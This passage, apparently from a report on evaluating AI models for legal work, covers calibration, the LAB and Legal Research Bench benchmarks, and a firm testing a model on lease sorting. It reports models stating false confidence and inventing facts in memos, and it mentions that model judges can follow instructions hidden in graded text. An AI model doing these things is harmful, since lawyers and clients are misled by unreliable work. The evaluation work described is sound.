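The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, on which zero is a perfect score. The tester groups the answers by confidence and finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

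Dahl and colleagues could not see the probabilities inside most of the models they tested, so they asked each question ten more times and used the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. The calibration error was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2, and all four were overconfident. GPT-4 gave the fewest false answers but was worse calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, so its mistakes were harder to spot by repeating the question. PaLM 2's low calibration error is no reason to prefer it, because a model that is usually wrong can still be well calibrated if its answers keep changing.

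The simpler approach is to ask the chatbot how sure it is. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, *Commit or Abstain?* had GPT-6 Luna state its confidence with each answer. When no holding was right, it chose one 60% of the time, and its average stated confidence in those wrong choices was 91%. Its calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions. Discarding answers below 90% confidence removed many of the wrong choices, but identifying 90% as the right cut-off required a set of questions whose answers were already settled.

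The decision models' probabilities are more useful. When a random question with no correct holding was compared with a random question that had one, the four models gave a higher probability of "none" to the question with no correct holding 73% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### What a wrong citation costs

Since the two kinds of model make different mistakes, *Commit or Abstain?* also tests combinations of them. Under the "veto" policy, the generative model's answer stands unless the decision model's probability of "none" exceeds a set threshold. Under the "agreement gate", an answer stands only if both models choose it, and a person reviews the rest. A third policy runs the decision model first and calls the generative model only when the decision model has low confidence, which mainly saves money.

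The agreement gate worked well for Gemini 3.8 Flash and pplx-decider. Gemini alone gave a wrong citation in 18.4% of questions, including those where it picked the wrong holding when the right one was on the list. The gate cut this to 9.4%, but it raised the share of unnecessary reviews, in which a question went back to a person although the right holding was available, from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a wrong citation is. The study scores each policy by a simple rule:

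cost = *k* × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

Here *k* is the number of unnecessary reviews that are as bad as one wrong citation. The gate and Gemini alone are equally good when 18.4*k* + 3.0 = 9.4*k* + 12.7, which gives *k* = 9.7 / 9.0, or about 1.08. The gate is therefore better if a wrong citation is more than about 8% worse than an unnecessary review.

The same calculation is much less favorable to Jev. The percentages in the table above and each model's overall accuracy imply that Jev alone gives a wrong citation in 18.1% of all questions, and Gemini in 18.7%. Jev cites a holding less often when none is right, but it picks the wrong holding more often when one is. It also leads to unnecessary reviews in 18.0% of questions, against 2.9% for Gemini. Jev alone is worth using instead of Gemini alone only if *k* is above roughly 25.

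The lawyer can also ignore both models and look up every citation. In this test, that would mean unnecessary reviews for the 68.6% of questions that had a right holding, and no wrong citations if the lawyer makes no mistakes. This is better than the agreement gate when 9.4*k* + 12.7 > 68.6, or *k* is above about 6. All of these break-even points depend on the share of questions with no right holding, which the study set at 31%. If authority were missing less often in practice, the gate and the full check would both need a higher *k* to be worthwhile.

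The study does not estimate *k* for legal work and identifies no existing estimate. Looking up a case takes a few minutes, and a false citation in a court filing can bring sanctions, so *k* for a filing must be far above 6. For a lawyer making a first list of cases to read, *k* may be close to 1, and checking where a second model disagrees is a quick way to decide which cases to read first.

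## Completing whole pieces of legal work

The lawyer with the supply contract will eventually need a document, such as a client memo or the termination letter. Writing it combines all the tasks covered so far. The letter has to rely on the right clause, apply "repeated delay" to the three deliveries, give the correct notice period and cite only cases that exist and support the point. If only the notice period is wrong, the termination may be invalid, and the client may become the party in breach.

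For this reason, tests of whole documents often use all-pass scoring. Lawyers write a rubric of pass-or-fail requirements for each task, and a task counts as done only if the work meets every one. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks done, and it falls quickly as the number of requirements grows. A model that meets each requirement 95% of the time, with independent errors, would meet all 20 requirements of a task only about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

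The main tests of whole pieces of legal work go beyond strict out-of-the-box use. Nearly all the models are general-purpose and have no legal training, but most work as agents, taking many steps and using tools. The Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) gives them a folder of client documents and software for reading and writing files, usually without internet access, so it tests document-supplied use with more tools than a chat window provides. In Legal Research Bench and the October 2025 study that compared ChatGPT with lawyers, the models could search, so those are retrieval results.

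### The Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, published the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task based on the $458 million purchase of an invented company, Crestview Software Solutions. The agent gets a short request from a partner and a folder with eight important contracts, plus papers that may not matter, such as an annual report. It has to find the change-of-control clauses, rate the risk from each and draft a memo for the deal team and the board.

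The rubric for this memo has 57 items on nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the files. Some items are simple, such as mentioning that the Pinnacle licence stops being exclusive after a change of control. Others require work across the whole folder, such as adding up the financial exposure under all the contracts. Grupen and colleagues defend all-pass scoring by arguing that a report with eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes.

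In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), 44 models attempted 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. On 19 November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first, meeting 96.3% of the criteria but completing only 27.1% of the tasks.

The public version of LAB had about 75,000 criteria for 1,250 tasks when it came out, or 60 per task. If the private tasks are similar and errors were independent, a model that meets 96.3% of criteria would complete 0.963^60, or about 10%, of tasks. Gemini 4 Argon completed almost three times as many, so its errors cluster, with some memos flawless and others missing several points. This is partly because Harvey's rubrics split each legal issue into four to nine items, so an agent that overlooks one contract can lose a whole group of items. Differences in rubric length also explain part of the gap. If half the tasks had 30 items and the other half 90, independent errors would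 give 18% instead of 10%.

The same figures give a rough idea of how much a failed memo misses. Missing 3.7% of 60 items is 2.2 items per task on average. Since 27% of the memos miss nothing, the others miss about three each. Adding three items may be quick, but the reviewing lawyer can't tell from the memo which ones are missing. To find out that it skipped a contract, the lawyer has to go back to the folder.

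All-pass rates this low are also hard to raise. If errors were independent, a model could fail no more than about one criterion in 570 to complete 90% of such tasks.

The ranking at the top is uncertain. Each task is worth 0.8 points, so Gemini 4 Argon's lead over Meta's Muse Ember, which scored 25.0%, is only two or three tasks and could easily be luck. Muse Ember cost $0.12 per task, and Gemini 4 Argon cost $10.55.

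*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led Harvey's own first test in May with 7.1%. Scores have risen since, but the judges, the software and some of the criteria have changed, so the rise is only a rough measure of progress. In the May runs, agents that checked their draft and then revised it scored 1.5 points higher on average, while agents that drafted without any later check scored 1.2 points lower. These are correlations, but the differences are large compared with a top score of 7.1%.

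### Legal Research Bench

Harvey's tasks come with all the documents the agent needs, but in Legal Research Bench, which Vals AI built, the agent gets only a question and has to find the law itself. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 413 questions on US law that 15 practising attorneys wrote, spending about four hours on each.

One of the public sample questions resembles the supply contract. A Virginia haulage company chooses two refrigerated trailers, and a finance company buys them and leases them to it. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the haulage company stops paying rent. The question is whether the haulage company can stop paying and whether the finance company is responsible for the defects.

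One agent answered no to both questions. It reasoned that the agreement was a "finance lease" under Virginia's commercial code because the haulier chose the trailers and saw the purchase contract before signing. It then reasoned that, in a finance lease between businesses, the customer's duty to pay becomes irrevocable once it accepts the goods, and any warranty claim is against the manufacturer. A client could lose money if any of these steps were wrong.

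The rubrics average 9.4 items, far fewer than in LAB, and the lawyers included only items that a correct answer must contain. The whole answer also fails if the agent cites a web address that is invalid or leads to something other than the claimed authority. In 4.3% of all runs, the answer met every rubric item but failed this source check.

Drozdov and colleagues tested 13 models released between February and June 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available points, weighted by importance, but got only 42.9% of the questions entirely right. Independent errors at that rate would leave about 23% of answers entirely right, so errors cluster, as in LAB. About 41% of all failures involved an item with the highest weight, such as the central legal conclusion, and many others involved a specific statute or controlling case.

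The newest ranking, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), is dated 5 November and uses 208 of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 55.8%, one question ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which each scored 55.3%.

Drozdov and colleagues also ran the 13 models without any tools, in a single reply, which is more relevant to a lawyer whose chatbot has no search. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best closed-book result, but its score fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. Some of the drop may come from the source check, because a model without web access has to recall web addresses as well as law. But Opus's share of the rubric points also fell, from 85.4% to 63.0%, so its answers were missing much of the law too.

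Questions that require reconciling authorities are the hardest, such as when courts disagree or two sets of rules apply to the same facts. The 13 models got 20.4% of these questions entirely right, compared with 29.9% of the rest, and every model did worse on them. The rubrics for these questions are slightly shorter than average, so rubric length can't explain the gap. Models scored close to their average on questions about whether a rule is still good law. That is a little surprising, because models apply recent amendments badly from memory, and it suggests that search largely fixes this problem.

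Taking more steps did not reliably improve results. Claude Opus 4.8 took the fewest steps of any model, about 12 per question, while Kimi K2.6 took almost 100 and got 15.5% of the questions right.

### The October 2025 comparison with lawyers

Neither benchmark measures how well a lawyer would do. The closest evidence is Vals AI's October 2025 study of 200 research questions, in which lawyers scored 69% overall and ChatGPT scored 74%. Those scores include partial credit, so they are not comparable with all-pass rates.

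Accuracy made up 50% of each score, the authority cited 40%, and presentation 10%. According to the legal technology site LawNext, the lawyers averaged 71% on accuracy, while ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average for the three legal products. On authority, ChatGPT scored 70% and the legal products averaged 76%. The lawyers took about 23 minutes per question.

The AI products did better than the lawyers on three quarters of the questions, by an average of 31 points, compared with an average of 9 points where the lawyers did better. But the lawyers had fewer zero scores and did better on four of the ten types of question. Their advantage was on questions that depended on context, judgment or the law of several jurisdictions.

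Two questions show how each side lost points. One asked whether a buyer in California can undo a purchase or claim triple damages when the "sponsor" used an unlicensed broker. The lawyers realised that this was about selling securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some answered as if it were about real estate. Another asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations. It generally does not, but there are exceptions. The AI products explained the exceptions and scored 80% to 100%, while the lawyers barely mentioned them and scored 18%.

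The lawyers may have been able to do better. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), they apparently had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send weak answers back. This is a fair objection to the headline that AI beats lawyers at research, but less of an objection to the study as a description of ordinary work, since plenty of research reaches clients without being sent back for improvement.

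The study also left out research for court filings. Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on the study, told Artificial Lawyer that this is where public chatbots have caused the big problems. ChatGPT's result dates from July 2025, several generations of models ago.

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the largest legal research vendors, did not take part, and vLex joined but withdrew before publication. As in the February 2025 edition, the results may therefore overstate how well legal products perform. This doesn't affect the comparison between ChatGPT and the lawyers.

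### Objections to the tests

Under all-pass scoring, a single flawed criterion can fail a good answer. Before the November run, Harvey removed 17 criteria from its private tasks because no answer could satisfy them. If each was in a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks (14%) had been impossible to pass. More such criteria may remain. LAB rubrics also grade formatting choices, so a memo can fail on formatting even if its analysis is perfect.

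Because a lawyer will review the draft anyway, an almost complete memo is still useful even though it fails the all-pass standard. The all-pass rate estimates how often a lawyer could send the work out unread, while the share of criteria met shows how much is already there for the reviewer to build on.

Another worry is that language models do the marking. Vals AI tested GPT-5.4, its judge for Legal Research Bench, against three attorneys on 45 answers. The judge matched the attorneys' majority verdict on whether an answer passed in 39 cases (86.7%), and the human baseline was 87.9%. On this small sample, the judge was about as consistent as a lawyer.

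LAB's longer rubrics create more opportunities for marking errors. A judge that wrongly failed 1% of correct items would reject 45% of perfect 60-item memos. Vals AI averages the results of two judges from different companies, which reduces the effect of errors that only one judge makes, but not of errors that both make.

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, finds that a task-specific rubric does the most to bring a model's marks into line with human ones. Both benchmarks have such rubrics. The review also reports that model judges' marks vary between runs, and that the judges favour long answers and can follow instructions hidden in the text they are marking. In Legal Research Bench, answer length was the only measure of effort associated with higher all-pass rates. Longer answers may cover more of the rubric, but a preference for length could also play a part.

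Commercial interests are harder to measure. Harvey's team decided what counts as good legal work in LAB (LawNext, 2026), and Harvey sells products to the firms that read the results. Low scores for models used on their own arguably benefit a company that sells software built around them. However, Harvey has published most of its tasks and rubrics, and other organisations run the benchmark independently. Vals AI disclosed that at least one company in its October 2025 study was a customer.

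Thomson Reuters, which did not take part in that study, now has its own benchmark. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that attorneys reviewed the company's CoCounsel product on 50 of the benchmark's tasks. Thomson Reuters built the product, chose the tasks and published the result, so the result deserves more caution than those from LAB or the Vals studies.

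No lawyers appear to have taken LAB or Legal Research Bench under all-pass scoring. A junior associate might also miss three items out of 60, especially in a first draft. The lawyers in the October 2025 study often lost marks by leaving out elements of the expected answer, and any such omission fails the whole task under all-pass scoring. The 27.1% figure therefore shows that the model's drafts need review, as an associate's do, but not that the model is worse than an associate.

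### A lead on one test does not carry over

Artificial Analysis, another testing company, also runs Harvey's 120 private tasks, but with its own judges and one extra rule. In its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the judges compare every document with the source files, and a task scores zero if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on an important point.

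The table compares the two runs of LAB with the November ranking on Legal Research Bench. The middle column covers only the 15 best entries, and a dash means the ranking has no score for that model.

| Model | LAB, Vals AI's run (44 models) | LAB with hallucination check | Legal Research Bench (91 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% (1st) | – | 54.8% (5th) |
| Muse Spark Open | 25.0% (3rd) | – | 38.5% (40th) |
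| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% (5th) | 13.1% | 53.4% (6th) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% (12th) | 15.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.2% (29th) | – | 50.5% (8th) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% (32nd) | 8.6% | 39.4% (36th) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% (37th) | 7.2% | – |

Muse Wonder Full is an exception in doing well on every test. Muse Spark Open is third on one Vals AI test and fortieth on the other. Claude Opus 5.5 is near the top in research but in the bottom half on LAB, and the scores don't show why. Claude Fable 5 leads LegalBench but is ninth on Legal Research Bench.

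The hallucination check explains some of the difference between the two runs of LAB. An ordinary rubric lists what a memo must contain, so a memo can satisfy every item and still include an invented fact. Among the 15 best entries, Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of criteria (96.0%), but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8% of the criteria, averaged 0.06 hallucinations and scored 15.0%. Gemini 4 Argon's 27.1% in the Vals AI run may therefore include some memos that a careful partner would have rejected.

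Astra for Law has the top score with the hallucination check, at 20.8%. OpenAI launched this version of its model, set up for legal research, in September (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*). It has a built-in legal search index, so it falls outside out-of-the-box use. It leads the ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra by about seven tasks.

Another company, Mercor, runs LAB on the public tasks. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* lists a top score of 27.4% on 1,749 tasks, close to the top score in the Vals AI run. But the public tasks and their rubrics are online, so later models may have trained on them. In Mercor's August ranking, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.7% of the tasks and the leader, Claude Opus 5, completed 17.8%. The gap is far smaller on Legal Research Bench, where GPT-5.6 Sol scores 48.1% and Claude Opus 5 scores 55.3%.

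Even within a single test, a model's overall rank is a poor guide to its performance in a particular field of law. In Legal Research Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol ties for first place on the health law questions, answering 80% entirely correctly. On family law, it answers 3 of the 22 questions entirely correctly (14%), while Gemini 4 Carbon answers 10.

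## Testing a model on one's own task before using it

A firm can find out how well a model will do the firm's own job by testing it on a few hundred of the firm's documents, which takes some lawyers' time. It can't learn this from published rankings. Suppose a client is buying a chain of shops with 4,000 leases, and the firm wants a general-purpose model to sort them by their assignment clauses, which govern whether a tenant may transfer its lease to someone else. The client needs to know which leases ban a transfer outright, which require the landlord's consent, which allow it freely and which don't address it.

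A test isn't always worth the time it takes. If a lawyer needs ten minutes per lease, reading all 4,000 takes about 667 hours, and having two lawyers each label 400 of them for a test takes about 133. With only 500 leases, the test would take longer than reading them all, which would take about 83 hours.

### Deciding what counts as good enough

The firm should first write down the four labels and the consequences of each mistake. If the model files an outright ban under "free to transfer", the client may pay for a shop it can't occupy. The opposite mistake wastes ten minutes of a lawyer's time. Recall on the bans therefore matters far more than overall accuracy.

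Lawyers who search millions of documents for litigation have worked on this problem for years, and much of the procedure here comes from them. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), advise legal teams to settle four things before a review starts: the recall and precision they need, the uncertainty they will accept, how common the relevant documents are, and how they will check the result. A one-page plan is enough for a simple matter. They reject the common belief that a review is complete at 75% or 80% recall, because the right target depends on the stakes. (Three of the five authors work at Relativity, which sells review software.)

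That plan should also set the pass mark, because a team that chooses it after seeing a score of 88% will be tempted to decide that 85% is enough.

### Building the gold set

The firm draws 400 leases at random, and two lawyers label each one without seeing the model's answers or each other's. Their labels for outright bans might look like this.

| | Second lawyer: ban | Second lawyer: no ban |
|---|---|---|
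| First lawyer: ban | 12 | 6 |
| First lawyer: no ban | 6 | 376 |

The lawyers agree on 388 of the 400 leases, or 97%, but nearly all of that agreement concerns leases that plainly contain no ban. Two other measures are more honest. Overlap is the number of leases that both call a ban, divided by the number that at least one does, which is 12 / 24, or 50%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

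kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each lawyer found a ban in 4.5% of the leases, so chance agreement is 0.045² + 0.955², or 0.914. Kappa is (0.97 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), or about 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Professionals often do worse. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) lists earlier studies in which the overlap between professional reviewers' judgments was 0.16 to 0.35. Even when a state archivist judged the same records twice, the overlap between the two sets of judgments was only 0.60 to 0.81.

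Disagreement often comes from a gap in the definitions. If a clause bans transfers except those within the tenant's corporate group, one lawyer may count it as an outright ban and the other may not. A third lawyer settles the 12 disputed leases, and the firm adds the resulting rules to the instructions for both people and the model.

### Fixing the prompt before scoring

The firm splits the gold set into 100 leases for writing the prompt and 300 for scoring it. The prompt writer can read the model's mistakes on the 100 and revise as often as necessary. The firm then freezes the prompt and scores it on the 300. If the writer adjusts the prompt after seeing those scores, it will fit those leases better than the other 3,600, and the firm will need to label new leases to get an unbiased score. For the same reason, Ahmadia and colleagues endorse an industry rule that the prompt writer should not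 be the person who labelled the scoring set.

The type of question also matters. Emory (2025), in *Case Study*, tested a generative review tool and found it better on issues that needed a close reading than on rules that combined several criteria or depended on dates. The model could therefore report what the assignment clause provides, and a spreadsheet could calculate which of those leases have more than five years to run.

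The test should also send requests in the same form as the real job will. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) compared asking 17 questions about a contract in one request with asking them one at a time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed one answer in 85 between the two formats. The small model Qwen-3.5-4B changed its answer about permission to copy in 18 of 30 contracts, and 12 of those changes were from right to wrong.

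Total scores can hide such changes. In one comparison, regrouping the questions reduced the number of correct answers by 24 in one category and increased it by 7 and 18 in the other two, so the total rose by one. The firm should keep the answer for every lease as well as the total.

### How many leases are enough

A score on a sample is only an estimate of the score on all the leases. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result at 95% confidence. For a share *p* correct out of *n*, with *z* = 1.96:

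interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Right answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 97 of 100 | 91.5% to 99.0% |
| 291 of 300 | 94.4% to 98.4% |
| 970 of 1,000 | 95.7% to 97.9% |

The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 93.7% to 100.3% for the first row, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The table's interval is also a sensible basis for a pass mark. If the firm requires the lower end to be at least 90%, a model needs at least 96 right out of 100.

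A model that makes no errors in a test may still make errors in use. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* leases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. A model that makes no errors in 300 leases could therefore still have an error rate of about 1%.

Rare categories need much larger samples. The usual formula for a margin of error *E* is:

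*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

If *p* is 50%, the most cautious assumption, and the margin is five points, *n* is 385. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that lawyers often misread this figure. To estimate recall that closely, the sample must contain 385 documents of the kind sought. If 5% of the leases contain a ban, that means labelling 7,700 leases, nearly twice as many as the client has.

The firm's 300 scoring leases would contain about 15 bans. A model that found 14 of them would have a recall of 93%, with an interval from 70% to 99%. The firm could add more bans by searching for words such as "shall not assign", but the search would mostly find plainly worded bans, which are the easiest for the model to find.

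### Comparing with staff and recording the errors

Someone who would otherwise do the sorting should label the same 300 leases at normal speed, and the firm should score that work against the same gold set. This person can't be one of the two lawyers who made the gold set, because their labels are the standard.

Staff scores are often lower than people expect. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared people and models at choosing research papers for a literature review. The human workflows and two runs of GPT-5.4 each kept 42% to 45% of the papers and found 82% to 83% of the eligible ones. The study counted only eligible papers that someone had later verified, so all its recall figures may be too high.

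Errors of different kinds need different remedies, so the firm should sort them while it scores.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missed text | A later amendment bans transfers, and the model relied on the original lease. |
| Wrong clause | The model classified the lease by its subletting clause. |
| Lost exception | The model recorded an outright ban, although transfers within the corporate group are allowed. |
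| Added assumption | The lease is silent, but the model answered that consent is required. |
| Unusable reply | The model wrote a paragraph instead of a label. |
| Doubtful gold label | On a second look, the lawyers agree with the model. |

Testers should watch especially for assumptions the model adds to a text. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a legal text supported a statement. For every language model and prompting method, the most common error was treating a statement as supported when the text left it open. Human annotators also disagreed mostly about whether a statement was supported or left open.

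### Looking for what the model missed

After the test, the model sorts all 4,000 leases. Suppose it flags 200 as bans and the lawyers, on reading them, confirm 180. An elusion test is a random sample from the pile that the model did not flag, here 3,800 leases, to see how many bans slipped through. The share found is the elusion rate, and it gives an estimate of recall:

recall = found / (found + elusion rate × size of the unflagged pile)

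If the lawyers read 300 of the unflagged leases and find no bans, the estimated recall is 100%. By the rule of three, though, up to 1% of the unflagged leases, or 38, could still contain bans, so recall could be as low as 180 / 218, or 83%.

A low elusion rate is easily mistaken for high recall. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a review of 500,000 documents leaves 491,500 unflagged, and reviewers find 10 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 of those, an elusion rate of only 0.67%. But if the whole collection contains 10,000 relevant documents, recall is about 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%.

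The test also misses errors that people make. In the usual litigation workflow, software ranks the documents and people read the highest-ranked ones. If the reviewers sample only the unread pile, they never find relevant documents that a colleague read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with five million documents. Reviewers have marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and nobody has read the rest. A sample of the unread pile suggests that it contains 80,000 relevant documents, so recall seems to be 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Samples of the other two piles show that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant are relevant, and that 300,000 of those marked irrelevant are relevant too. Recall is then 225,000 / (225,000 + 300,000 + 80,000), or 37%.

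The invented error rates are extreme, but the effect is real. ACEDS cites a 2024 comparison in which sampling only the unread pile overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argued that recall should cover the whole effort, including keyword searches and human readers. In the lease project, the firm should therefore also recheck some of the 20 flagged leases that its own lawyers cleared.

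US courts differ in how much checking they require. ACEDS reports that in 2025 a judge in litigation over insulin prices rejected a defendant's plan to sample only the unreviewed documents and ordered samples from the whole collection. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) describes a July 2026 ruling that LinkedIn need not disclose elusion estimates for its AI review. The plaintiffs had not identified any specific gap in what LinkedIn handed over.

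### How generative models have done in document review

The most discussed recent study, published by the US law firm Redgrave in June 2026, compared two ways of finding relevant documents among 45,004 from a public archive on the opioid industry. One used Relativity's aiR for Review. Its language model works from a written prompt and its built-in training and does not learn from the documents it reads, according to Relativity (*aiR for Review*). That makes it close to zero-shot use of a general-purpose model. The other used 24 people and older software that learns from reviewers' decisions. An expert labelled 1,000 random documents without seeing either method's results and found 73 relevant ones.

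| | Recall (95% interval) | Precision (95% interval) | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiR | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 18 |
| Review team | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) | 1,123 |

The team's software had reported 100% recall based on its own pile of unread documents. Keeling, one of the study's authors, argues in *Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's blog, that finding more of the relevant documents justified the extra false alarms.

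Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and concluded that the two recall figures aren't comparable. In the team's process, a human reviewer made the final decision on each document, but nobody reviewed aiR's choices. If the reviewers' labels are treated as final for both systems, recall is 59.5% for aiR and 64% for the team's older software. If the software's choices are treated as final for both, recall is 88% for aiR and 97.2% for the older software, though at a review cost that few courts would consider proportionate. The reviewers had also rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so much of the gap comes from disagreement about relevance.

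Cormack and Grossman also found that an older method, trained on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions, roughly matched aiR. They developed that method themselves, and the study covers only one heavily publicised subject and its prompts are confidential. Their analysis is still convincing on the main point because it uses the same documents and the same expert. The study shows that a prompted model can match a conventional review with far less labour, which is a considerable result, but it does not show that the model finds more.

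An earlier trial looked more favourable to the model. *Beyond the Bar* gave GPT-4 the written instructions that human reviewers receive in a live case, and Ahmadia and colleagues reported recall of about 96% for the model and 55% for the human reviewers.

The Redgrave study also shows a weakness in a common way of correcting gold labels. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that labellers first work blind, then see the software's answer wherever they disagree with it, and log every change of mind. Redgrave's expert looked again at 151 documents that aiR had flagged and the expert had not. With aiR's reasoning on screen, the expert changed 10 labels to relevant and six to borderline. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, objects that nobody checked whether the expert changed the labels because the reasoning was right or merely because it was persuasive. The expert also never saw arguments that documents already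 marked relevant were not. A firm can reduce this problem by giving disputed leases to a third lawyer who doesn't know which label came from the model.

### Repeat runs, leaked answers and other languages

One run is not enough, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked models 20 times which side should win each dispute, and even the steadiest, Claude 3.5, changed sides on 10.6% of the questions. Newer models are much steadier on easier tasks. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, GPT-6 Astra changed 4 of 510 contract labels when given the same request again. Running the frozen prompt three times on the scoring set is an easy way to check how stable the labels are, and the leases whose labels change are worth reading.

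A model is unlikely to have been trained on the firm's private leases, but it may have been trained on standard forms and leases attached to public filings. Memorisation seems to be a minor problem when the document is in the prompt, as it was in the tests on court decisions. The firm can still check for it easily by copying 50 leases, changing the names, addresses and clause numbers, and seeing whether the labels stay the same. In another copy, it can turn permissions into bans and see whether the labels change.

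A lower score on the altered leases would not prove memorisation. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) used computer-generated puzzles and found that changing only the names and statements could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Whatever the cause, the firm would have learned that the model is less reliable than its first score suggested.

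Leases in another language or under another country's law need their own scores. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested how the older Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the fairness of online terms of service. A more assertive prompt helped slightly in every language and most in English. A prompt refined on English leases may therefore help less with French ones. Averages can also hide a weak spot within one language. *There is no free benchmark* (2026), by Guha, Zhang and colleagues, describes a model that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays. It scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5, but only 0.77 for the untreated patients who needed it most. In the lease project, the weak spot might be one landlord's unusual old template.

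### Using a model to mark the answers

A simple program can compare labels with a gold set. If the firm instead wants a written summary of each assignment clause, a person or a second model has to mark the summaries. The second model is cheaper, but how well it marks depends on the task and on who or what wrote the summaries.

In *GradeLegal* (2026), GPT-5 marked German law exams using a sample solution and a marking scheme. Its agreement with expert markers was 0.911 in public law and 0.599 in criminal law, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *BenGER* (2026), another German study, found that its model judge's marks differed from the human average by only 0.01 points. But when it tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human marker, the model passed on answers written by people and failed on answers written by models. The study had few reviewers, but the failure is relevant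 to a firm testing a model, because the firm would be marking answers written by a model.

Model judges can be too strict or too generous. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, but it accepted only 62% of the answers while people accepted 72%, so its scores would understate a model's performance by ten points. GPT-4o was too generous in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), where it marked exam papers for a Polish public procurement tribunal. It scored every paper higher than the official committee had, and gave the best paper 90 points and a much weaker one 85.

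A model used as a judge may give consistent verdicts that are still wrong. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to check facts extracted from company filings, and two runs gave the same verdict on 95% to 97% of the records. GPT-6.2 Sol, from another developer, agreed with Claude on only 86%. Rewording the judge's prompt can also change its verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two prompts with the same meaning led to different majority verdicts on several of ten questions.

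Nagl argues that an acceptable marking method must agree with human markers, apply a stated standard and justify its result. The firm can write a checklist for each summary, then have two lawyers and the model mark the same 50 model-written summaries. It can then use the model for marking only if the model disagrees with the lawyers no more than they disagree with each other.

### Retesting when the model changes

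A good result applies only to the model, prompt and kind of document tested. Ahmadia and colleagues advise that a new test may be necessary if any of the three changes. The supplier of a chat product can replace the model without the firm doing anything, and some newer models score lower on LegalBench than their predecessors.

The firm can rerun the frozen prompt with the new model on the same 300 leases, if nobody has used those leases to improve the prompt. Only the leases on which the two models differ help show which is better. Suppose the old model got 285 right and the new one gets 293, correcting 12 old mistakes and making 4 new ones. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the firm should read the four new mistakes before switching, especially if they are missed bans.

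### Who should build legal benchmarks?

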